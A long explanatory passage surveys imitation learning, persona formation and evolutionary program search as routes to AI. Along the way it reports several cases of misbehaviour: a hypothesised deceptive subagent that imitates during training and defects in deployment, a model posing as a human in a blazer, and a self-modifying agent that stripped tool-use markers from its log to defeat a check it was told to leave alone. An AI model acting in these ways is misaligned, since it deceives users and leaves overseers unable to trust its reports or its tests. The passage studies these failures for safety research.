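An advanced imitator might also contain a goal-seeking part that uses the imitation for its own purposes. Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments, most of which raise this possibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, argued in 2008 that good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about. A part that makes those decisions has accurate prediction as its goal and could pursue it better by controlling the world's computers. Cohen and Hutter answer that the part's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation, so the simplest theory it could form is that they never will.

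In 2023, Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine able to simulate someone reasoning about means and ends must contain that ability. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is not the same as carrying it out. To predict a manufacturer, an imitator may need to work out which emails and payments would get computers built, but it can do this without sending the emails or making the payments.

David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve the goal" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve the goal as a human would". An imitator that used the simpler description might pursue the goal by any available means. But people who work hard at something do not first take over the world to make sure they succeed, so their behaviour is easy to distinguish from a perfect optimizer's.

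The most elaborate argument adapts one from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In it, a subagent, a part of the network with a goal of its own, imitates people well during training so that training will not alter it. Once the machine is in use, the subagent stops imitating them and pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter make two main replies. First, the subagent would have to believe that its world continues after the next adjustment to the network, and predicting people does not require this belief. Second, its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating, which takes no intelligence. Training would tend to put the subagent's parameters to better use, whatever the subagent wanted.

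Cohen and Hutter concede that this last reply depends on the machine's design and is not decisive. Together, their replies make it seem unlikely that a hidden part of a pure imitator would take over. They are less confident about reinforcement learning, and think that sufficiently capable machines that learn to plan over the long term might well cause human extinction. Most of today's assistants also go through reinforcement learning, so the argument for imitation covers only part of their training.

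### Keeping a reward-seeker close to an imitator

Developers often try to carry over the safety of imitation by penalizing a model for moving too far from the imitator it started as. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the new agent takes action a, β(a) is the imitator's probability, and the sum is over all actions. If the imitator gives an action a probability of one in 1,000, the penalty for always taking it is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the imitator's probability is zero, the penalty is infinite. If the imitator were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person, the penalty would therefore rule out anything that person would never do.

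*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that an ideal predictor of that person gives much weaker protection. The predictor considers every computable model of the person and gives shorter programs more initial weight. For each model, it also considers an altered version that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and maximizes reward from then on. If this change adds 20 bits to the program, the altered version starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. The two make identical predictions until the event, so no earlier data can change that ratio.

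When the event occurs, the predictor must still assign a probability of roughly one in a million to the human starting to maximize reward. An agent can exploit this by maximizing reward itself, for a total penalty of about 20 bits however long it continues, even though the human might never have behaved that way. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving car companies, which keep encountering new road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

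The researchers also trained a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, by reinforcement learning with a penalty of this kind. The original model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited them. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. The experiment also does not settle whether the behaviour that earns the most reward is usually simple, as the theory assumes.

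They propose replacing the ordinary predictor with the imitator that asks for help. In the complaints example, the imitator gives threatening to sue a probability of zero, so an agent required to stay close to it would incur an infinite penalty for making the threat. The principle becomes "Don't do anything I mightn't do". But the exact method would take far too much computation, and they had no way to test a practical version.

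### The case against modelling people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant recommend more research on machines that do not model people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, they imagine asking an advanced machine to design a city's transit system. Engineers test it on invented cities, and its designs look sensible. If the machine knows a lot about transport and little about people, the designs probably look good because they are good. If it has learned what people approve of, they may look good because it has learned to please the engineers. They compare this to a student who studies past examination papers instead of the subject, so a high mark no longer shows how well he knows it.

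Knowledge of people also makes faults more dangerous. If a programming error makes a machine pursue the opposite of its intended goal, the result is likely to be worse when the goal concerns human welfare than when it concerns puzzles. A machine that understands people is better able to manipulate them. A detailed enough model of a person might even be capable of suffering.

These reasons count more against imitation than against most other methods, because an imitator is a model of people from the outset. But Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a machine without such a model would be hard to use well. People would have to specify each task without relying on the machine to work out what they mean, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about the person who set it. They conclude that designers should model people very well or not at all, and should decide which early on.

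*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) presents a debate between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher. The main counterargument is that people can hardly supervise a machine's reasoning without the machine learning about them, so avoiding human models would mean giving up a potentially valuable safeguard. Silver's new company, which trains without human data, may come closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant recommend, although Silver has other reasons for this approach.

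### Characters from the training text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns from human writing to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, training a model to give an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

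This would explain some odd experimental results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code for people who had asked for ordinary code, and its answers began to include wishes to harm humans or take over the world. When the requests asked for insecure code, this broader change did not occur. A programmer who secretly inserts security holes is probably malicious, but one who does so on request may only be following instructions.

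Some characters in the training text don't behave like real people. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal. The model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal, and think the model drew on familiar portrayals of AI.

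Authors describe many things they would never do, which complicates the argument from human restraint. Gwern Branwen's fiction raised the possibility that an imitator could treat its own actions as part of a story about a superintelligence and continue the story to its usual end. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human author knows how to take over the world, so an imitation of one could not write a plan that worked. That seems right for world domination, but plenty of authors could write a character who gives dangerous advice about electrical wiring, and an imitation of them could too.

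In the main experiment of *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human character advises another. In some of the stories, the adviser is helpful until the other character insults him, and then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. When only 100 of the stories were of this kind, the trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with rude users. In one conversation, a trained model gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after a rude message.

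The effect also depended on the kind of character. When helpful characters habitually talked about bees and dismissive ones about crows, the Assistant mainly picked up the habit of talking about bees. It also copied characters from elite universities more than otherwise identical characters from less prestigious ones. A villain in the training text may therefore do less harm than a pleasant, knowledgeable character with one vicious habit. None of the stories contained an AI, and *Story Imprinting* notes that this may conflict with the persona selection model.

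These characters may be hard to remove later. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to four character traits. In the model OLMo-3, these directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training and could still be used to steer the finished assistant. Later training changed how strongly the traits showed but did not erase the directions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may end up with values its developers never intended.

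The persona selection model may not account for everything an assistant does. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the underlying network has goals apart from those of the character it plays. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict whether further training will produce a more or less coherent character. The safety argument needs a coherent character, because we can infer little from a person's good conduct in one situation if the imitator behaves like somebody else in the next.

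### Counterfeit people

An imitator can also mislead the people who deal with it. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that, while running a vending-machine business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They suggest that such claims arise because the model draws on human characters when it plays the Assistant. If so, a machine may pretend to be human without being asked to.

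The philosopher Daniel Dennett called machines that pass for human "counterfeit people" in a 2023 article for The Atlantic, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*. He compared them to counterfeit money, which harms whoever accepts it and also makes everyone else less willing to trust genuine notes. Dennett wanted the law to punish anyone who makes counterfeit people or passes them on. He also suggested a kind of watermark that other devices could detect, like the patterns that stop photocopiers from copying banknotes.

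Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later led Microsoft's AI division, argued in a 2025 essay on "seemingly conscious AI" that developers would soon be able to build machines that appear conscious, whether or not they are. He feared that many people would believe these machines were conscious and campaign for their rights. Labeling the machines as AI would not remove this danger, because a user may know she is talking to software and still become convinced that it suffers. Suleyman wanted developers to leave out features that create this impression. His advice would be a mistake if some machines really were conscious, since it would hide the signs that might lead people to treat them decently.

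A human-like manner also has advantages. People already know how to hold a conversation, so they need little training to use a machine that can hold one. Someone rehearsing a job interview or an apology needs a partner who reacts as a person would. If the persona selection model is right, a human-like manner may also make models safer, because a model trained to respond coldly to distressed users might learn to play a cold character in general. Most of these benefits remain when users know they are talking to a machine. For example, a person can still rehearse an apology just as well.

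China has had rules specifically for human-like interaction services since 15 July 2026. A draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required providers to tell users they were dealing with AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and step in when they showed signs of dependence. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents, so users may lose some useful services along with the harmful ones.

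Disclosure deals with Dennett's problem better than with dependence, since a lonely user can become dependent on a companion she has always known to be a machine, especially if it flatters her. The draft's duty to step in addresses dependence more directly. But to notice that a user has become dependent, a provider has to monitor her emotional state, and a machine that does this monitoring needs the kind of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid.

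## Evolving programs to meet a criterion set by people

Instead of copying people, a developer can copy evolution, the process that produced them. In 1966 Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh published *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*, a book about breeding small programs. *Evolutionary Programming*, a set of course slides on this work, says they did not start from human thought because, although people seem very intelligent, nothing suggests that they are the most intelligent creatures that could exist. According to the slides, Fogel also thought AI had made slow progress because researchers required programs to do a task as a person would.

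The book defines intelligent behaviour as predicting one's environment and turning each prediction into a suitable response, given some goal. A machine could do this without resembling a person. *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1965) had already described the simplest version of the method. A random mutation of one machine produces an offspring, both machines replay the recorded history, and the one with the higher score becomes the next parent. Turing expected the experimenter who compared child machines to think of improvements himself, whereas here the changes are random. The selection is still artificial, because people wrote the rule that scores the machines.

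### Breeding a machine that predicts

Fogel's programs were finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a few states. Each time it reads a symbol, it outputs a symbol and either changes state or stays in the same one. In Fogel's programs, the output was a prediction of the next symbol.

Suppose the sequence is 0110110110, and the first machine follows these rules, starting in state A:

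| State | Symbol read | Prediction | Next state |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | A |
| A | 1 | 1 | A |
| B | 0 | 0 | A |
| B | 1 | 0 | A |

This machine never leaves state A, so it predicts 1 every time. A round of evolution goes as follows:

1. Population: the experimenter starts with three copies of the machine.
2. Mutation: each copy produces one offspring with a random change. The change may add or delete a state, redirect a move between states, or alter the starting state.
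3. Scoring: all six machines predict the nine symbols that follow the first. The score is the share they get right, minus 0.01 for each state.
4. Retention: the best three become the parents of the next round.

| Machine | Correct out of 9 | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each of the three parents | 6 | 0.647 |
| Offspring that moves from A to B on reading 1 | 9 | 0.980 |
| Offspring without state B | 6 | 0.657 |
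| Offspring that starts in B | 5 | 0.536 |

The first offspring uses state B to remember that it has just seen a single 1, and it predicts perfectly. Nobody had to work out that the problem needs a memory. The second offspring predicts as well as its parent with fewer states, so it also survives, along with one parent. Without the penalty, machines could grow until they stored the whole sequence.

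In the original experiments, the machines started with five states and had to predict a repeating pattern of twelve symbols. After several thousand generations they had between eight and ten states. In one run, the machines predicted perfectly after the nineteenth symbol. A penalty of 0.01 per state produced much smaller machines that predicted worse only at the beginning.

A harder test used a sequence with a 1 for every prime number and a 0 for every other number. The machines came to predict well with very few states, but they had discovered little arithmetic. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, so a machine that always predicts 0 is right for 75 of the first 100 numbers and 832 of the first 1,000. The experimenters then changed the score so that a correct 1 earned as many points as there had been 0s before it. The new machines learned that multiples of 2 and 3 are not prime, and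 there were hints that they were learning the same about multiples of 5.

The slides also report that the evolving machines consistently beat people at predicting the next symbol from the previous ten. However, the machines did badly at grouping similar-looking signals, which people find easy. The experimenters had hoped that a machine evolved to predict one signal would also predict similar-looking signals well, which would have sorted the signals into groups, but it did not. The slides' defence is that nobody required the machines to see the similarities that people see. That is a fair defence against the imitation standard, but a weak one here, since the experimenters had chosen the grouping as their own criterion.

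### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Scoring programs by their progress toward a goal can keep a population from reaching it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), where they evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious score is how close to the exit the robot finishes. But in their harder maze, some dead ends lay close to the exit, separated from it by a wall. A robot that drove into one scored well, and any variant that started along the longer route to the exit scored worse.

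Lehman and Stanley therefore ignored the exit and rewarded each robot for finishing somewhere new:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's final position, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones. If k is 3, a robot that stops 6, 7 and 8 metres from its nearest neighbours scores 7. One that stops in a crowded dead end, half a metre from each of three others, scores 0.5. Once robots have filled the places that are easy to reach, a new robot can score well only by reaching a difficult one. In 39 of 40 runs, novelty search found a robot that reached the exit, compared with 3 runs for the search that rewarded closeness to the exit.

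Novelty search depends on a limit to the number of ways to be new. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could always reach new places by wandering off, and the search rarely found the exit. People also still choose what counts as new. If Lehman and Stanley had compared wheel speeds instead of final positions, the population might have filled with robots that spun in place in different ways.

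### Evolution as a proof of concept

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, gave selection a much larger job in a 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms. He thought that most researchers were trying to discover the components of intelligence one by one, in the hope of combining them later. He proposed an algorithm that would search for the components itself. It would design the networks, the rules by which they learn, and the environments in which they train. His argument runs roughly as follows:

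1. In machine learning, components that a computer has learned have repeatedly replaced components that people designed by hand.
2. Evolution on Earth is the one process known to have produced general intelligence, and it had no designer.
3. An algorithm could carry out a similar search faster, without simulating every detail of life on Earth.
4. Such an algorithm may therefore produce general AI, perhaps sooner than people can build it by hand.

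*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, examined evidence like that in the second premise. If a blind process could produce intelligence, it seems engineers with foresight should be able to do it too. But only intelligent beings can ask whether evolution produced intelligence on their planet. Suppose intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand, or on only one in a billion billion. In a large enough universe it evolves somewhere in either case, and everyone who looks will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. Both hypotheses predict this observation, so it may not favour either.

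How much this weakens the evidence depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which is disputed. On one view, we should favour hypotheses under which there are more observers, which are those that make intelligence easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom found less controversial evidence in abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses and crows can solve problems, although their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Our existence does not depend on octopuses being clever, so their cleverness suggests that some of the steps to intelligence are not very hard. It is little evidence about steps that only our ancestors took, such as developing language.

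Even a repeatable process may cost too much to repeat. Suppose that the animals alive at any time have 10²⁵ neurons between them, that simulating a neuron takes a thousand operations a second, and that the simulation must cover a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is

10²⁵ × 10³ × 3 × 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations.

A data centre that performs 10²¹ operations a second would need about ten million billion years for this search, even without simulating the world the animals live in. Engineers could certainly search more efficiently because, as Shulman and Bostrom observe, evolution was not aimed at intelligence, and much of the selection was for other traits, such as resistance to disease. But a search that needed only a trillionth of the computation would still take this data centre nearly ten thousand years. Clune's second premise shows that general intelligence can evolve,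 but not that anyone has the computing power to evolve it from scratch.

### AlphaEvolve

More recent systems avoid most of this work by starting from what people have already written. A random change to a program usually breaks it, but a language model trained on code can suggest changes that a programmer would try. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman and colleagues, 2023) as an early case in which such a model wrote the mutations.

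Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the following loop:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with some other programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt.
3. One of two Gemini models, a fast one or a more capable one, proposes an edit.
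4. The system applies the edit and runs the new program, starting with easy tests so that it can discard bad versions cheaply.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, which keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one.

The loop is a form of artificial selection because the user writes the scoring function, though *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as mimicking natural selection.

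The best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks and using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Other methods use fewer than 49, but they can't be used repeatedly on larger matrices. The new one can, and its saving grows with each repetition. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five levels of 4 × 4 blocks, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so the new method needs about a tenth fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

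Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that an evolved scheduling rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Another evolved program made an operation used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster. This shortened the training of Gemini, whose models write AlphaEvolve's mutations, by 1 per cent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the logistics company FM Logistic used the system to improve its routes by 10.4 per cent.

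The commercial figures are the company's own, but anyone can check the mathematical results, and groups outside Google have had similar success. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Cognizant's *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* (August 2026) describes an agent based on Claude that repeatedly rewrote its own program for packing 27 circles into a square. The agent beat a record from 2011 by 0.023 per cent.

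AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions from its language models. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used smaller models and needed millions. Testing the suggestions can take more computing than generating them. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. A thousand such tests would take one machine more than eleven years, so the system runs them in parallel.

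### Human text as the source of variation

In the search that led to the 48-multiplication method, language models produced variants of a program by imitating human work, and a selection process chose among them. The models' edits included switching to a different version of a standard training algorithm, adding random noise, and penalizing numbers far from a whole or half number. People who train neural networks had used similar tricks for years, and the models' training data described them. It took 15 successive mutations to combine such tricks into a program that found the new method.

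Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better as its language models improve, as one would expect if the quality of the variants matters. The models had also gone through reinforcement learning, so their suggestions do not come from imitation alone. But their knowledge came largely from people, so AlphaEvolve is evidence that a system built on human data can go beyond human knowledge. It found something nobody had known because a program could test each suggestion. Silver and Sutton would presumably attribute the discovery to the testing, but testing would have found little if the variants had been random strings of symbols.

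### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves whatever program the user supplies, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

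The system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the software around it, including its tools and workflow. Only the software changes. In each round, the system picks a parent agent from an archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement, which the parent then makes to its own code. The resulting agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive as long as it runs and can still edit code, even if it does worse than its parent.

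An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40 per cent and has none gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to pick the weaker agent. This serves a similar purpose to novelty search, and it seems to have helped. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, include two that did worse than their own parents.

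After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. On a sample of 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The score of 30.7 per cent on the whole of Polyglot is more reliable, because the highest of 80 agents' scores on a small sample is probably due partly to luck. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also improved on Polyglot, from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent, and kept its advantage when the researchers swapped in other language models, so the improvements were fairly general. They included a tool that edits part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best.

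One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Versions without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each and improved less. The best openly available agent designed by people solved 51 per cent of the same tasks, and the evolved agent roughly matched it. However, the run started with a language model that had cost far more than $22,000 to train.

### Evolving the method of improvement

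The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because an agent improves itself by rewriting its own code. An agent that evolved to write better poems would not necessarily get better at this. The instructions for finding improvements stay fixed.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made those instructions part of the program that evolves. A hyperagent contains one component that does the task and another that proposes changes to both components. On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. They significantly outperformed it at predicting whether reviewers would accept a research paper and at designing rewards for simulated robots. They also developed ways to improve themselves, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking their performance.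 The researchers then tested hyperagents that had evolved on the paper-review and robot-reward tasks on marking solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems. The hyperagents still produced better agents, and nearly all the benefit came from the component that proposes changes.

This is the best evidence so far that selection can improve the process of improvement, but the language models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes the score that guides evolution. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it uses a measure of all of an agent's descendants, since a mediocre agent can have excellent offspring.

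### Scoring well in the wrong way

Selection favours whatever scores well, whether or not the person who wrote the score would approve. Researchers call this specification gaming, and Fogel's prime-number machines were an early case. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Lehman, Clune and many colleagues collected others:

- Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their speed, hoping that they would learn to walk. Some grew tall and fell over.
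- A program that repairs software by evolution had to fix a faulty sorting routine. The test looked for items in the wrong order, so the evolved version returned an empty list.
- In a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, one program evolved to play absurdly distant moves. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board, and crashed.
- Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognize the test and stop copying while it lasted.

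None of these programs intended to cheat. The creatures that fell over, for example, could not know what Sims wanted. Intent is harder to rule out when a language model writes the mutations, because the model may understand both the task and the test.

Researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to evolve agents that did not invent reports of running tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote such reports, instead of running the tool, when it had a lot of text to keep track of. Whenever an agent really used a tool, the software added special markers to its log. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had copied them into an invented report. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check found nothing to count. The highest score without tampering was 1.67 out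 of 2.

The edit replaced the markers with a neater format, so it looks like innocent tidying that perhaps disabled the test by accident. During selection, an accidental edit of this kind scores as well as a deliberate one. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, which they found made gaming less frequent but did not prevent it. In this case, people discovered the trick by reading the agent's code, which gets harder as agents become more complicated.

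A better criterion also helps, but finding one takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The figures for computing cost do not include this human labour.

Mathematical proof can close some of the remaining gaps. In November, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush announced in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (2026) that teams of agents based on Gemini 4 had found programs for quantum computers that need fewer resources. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), several teams worked independently on each problem, and an idea went into a shared notebook only after Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, had verified it. This resembles evolution, though the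 coverage does not describe it that way, because the teams' ideas varied, a test eliminated some, and later ideas built on those that passed.

The estimated resources needed for a simulation of nuclear fusion fell by a factor of 11.8. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos* (2026) explains that this estimate multiplies the number of logical qubits, the machine's error-protected units of memory, by the number of operations of a demanding type. The number of qubits fell only from 5,650 to 4,338, so the number of operations must have fallen about ninefold. These figures come from Google, and nobody can yet run the programs because existing quantum computers are too small.

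An agent can pass Lean's check by returning an empty list only if the specification allows one. But people still have to write the specification. They can do this for a quantum circuit, whose correct output can be defined mathematically. Nobody has written one for good medical advice or a helpful assistant, so developers who select systems for those jobs have to rely on tests that a system can pass without doing the job well.

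## Survival in an environment as the only criterion

Programs can score well in ways the designer of the score never wanted, and some researchers have responded by setting no score at all. They expect intelligence to arise wherever systems must cope with an environment to keep existing, because those that cope badly disappear.

The biologist Thomas Ray tried using survival as the only criterion for computer programs. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argued that artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection, because programmers can only reward what they have thought of. If programs copied themselves, they might come to exploit one another in ways that no programmer would have thought to reward.

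### Tierra

Ray's system, Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), is a simulated computer with room in its memory for about 60,000 instructions. He wrote a single program for it, 80 instructions long, that did nothing except copy itself. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, describes how it works:

1. The program finds the markers at its own beginning and end, and works out its length from them.
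2. It reserves a block of memory of that length and copies itself there, one instruction at a time.
3. The copy starts to run as a separate program, and the original begins another copy.
4. The system gives each program a short turn on the processor.
5. Once memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally takes the oldest first, but a program that makes errors moves up the queue.
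6. Now and then the system flips a random bit, so some copies differ from their parents.

Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger that without the reaper, the creatures would live forever and leave no room for others to be born. A program's fitness depends on how fast it copies itself and how long it escapes deletion, and no part of the system measures how good the program is.

A program can't write to another program's memory, but it can run the instructions it finds there, which made parasites possible. The original program marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its end with 1110. If a mutation flips the third digit of the first pattern, the program treats the start of its copying routine as its end. It then measures its length as 45 instructions and produces an offspring of that length, with no copying routine. The offspring can't reproduce alone, but when it searches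 for a copying routine, it may find a neighbour's and run that. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. When they became too common, many could no longer find a host and died, and the hosts then recovered.

Evolution then produced programs of 79 instructions that resisted the parasites, though some parasites of 51 instructions overcame this resistance. Other programs evolved a copying routine that never returned control to the parasite, which from then on copied its host instead of itself. These hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Their successors, 61 instructions long, could reproduce only beside similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions appeared between the cooperating programs and captured control as it passed from one to another. The sequence took about a billion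 executed instructions.

Selection also made the programs more efficient. Some shrank to 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to make a copy, compared with 839 for the original. In another run, a program evolved that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, so it checked only a third as often whether it had finished. Human programmers use the same technique and call it unrolling the loop.

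Ray designed none of this behaviour into the original program, so the results support his claim about creativity. They are weaker evidence about intelligence, because all of these improvements concern copying, the only problem that Tierra poses. The designer of an environment can also strongly influence evolution without scoring the programs, as Ray did through the length of each program's turn on the processor. Equal turns favour short programs. When he gave longer programs more than a proportional share of processor time, programs grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions.

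### Staying alive in games and robot simulations

*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) applied the idea to tasks normally used to test reinforcement learning. Each organism was a neural network with 32 hidden neurons and occupied one cell in a row. At every time step, it had some chance of placing a copy, with random changes to its connections, in a neighbouring cell if that cell was empty. Organisms received no reward, and each died when it met the environment's condition for death.

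Suppose the chance of copying is 1 in 100 per step. An organism that lasts 100 steps gets one attempt on average, and one that lasts 1,500 steps gets fifteen. The first environment was a cart with a pole balanced on it, in a row of 32 cells, and an organism died when its pole tipped too far. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 steps on average. The average jumped to 1,500 around the 225th organism. An organism that never dropped the pole appeared soon after the 300th, and its descendants filled the row.

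The results in other environments were often ingenious:

| Environment | Cause of death | Behaviour that evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Conceding a point | Holding the paddle where the opponent always returns the ball, so that the rally never ends |
| Boxing | Taking one punch | Punching from a corner, which makes the opponent keep backing away |
| Space Invaders | The end of the game, even by winning | Shooting every alien except one, then dodging its fire |
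| Pong, with points as food | Conceding a point or starving | Using the side of the paddle to score occasionally without conceding |
| Robot arm, with targets as food | Starving | Spinning fast enough to sweep over every possible target |
| BattleZone, with destroyed tanks as food | Losing five lives or starving | Dodging and returning fire |

The BattleZone organism destroyed a median of 102 enemy vehicles over its five lives. This was comparable with many of the best published results, though several systems had done better. Reaching it took about a day on a single processor core. When Schmidgall and Hays removed the need for food, the organisms just drove around avoiding other tanks.

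The method struggled when chance affected survival. In a simulation of a two-legged robot with some randomness in its movements, the population repeatedly improved and then crashed, and sometimes it died out. Each organism lives only once, so a good one can fall over early by chance, while mutations spoil many of the survivors' copies. The population became much more stable when only 10 per cent of copies mutated and copies could go into any cell. Schmidgall and Hays acknowledge that some other environments were hard to solve or hard to restate in terms of life and death. They also built in the copying process, so it could not evolve as it did in Tierra.

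The experimenters' claim to have done without objectives is too strong. In the usual version of the pole task, a program earns a point for each step that the pole stays up, so its score is how long it lasts. Here, lasting longer brought more copies instead of more points, but the experimenters still made dropping the pole fatal because they wanted it balanced. They added food when survival alone did not produce the behaviour they wanted. A rule like this, set in advance by people, makes the selection artificial, much as it was when Fogel scored his predicting machines.

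The one real difference from an ordinary score is that selection by survival stops once every organism is good enough, while a score can go on favouring improvement. When every organism in the row can balance its pole forever, no cell becomes free, no copies appear and evolution stops.

### Whether a designed machine would stop working

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, makes a bolder claim for survival. He argues that no other criterion can keep a machine at work once it is much more intelligent than people. His argument concerns utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome, and runs as follows:

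1. An intelligent system acts to make its utility as high as possible.
2. In a designed system, either the utility function or the means of consulting it is part of the system's own program.
3. A superintelligence can defeat any protection that people put around that function.
4. Changing the function so that it always gives infinity produces more utility than any work could.
5. A designed superintelligence will therefore eventually make this change and become inert.
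6. An evolved system has no explicit function of this kind. Its implicit goal is to persist, and evolution weeds out variants that stop pursuing it.
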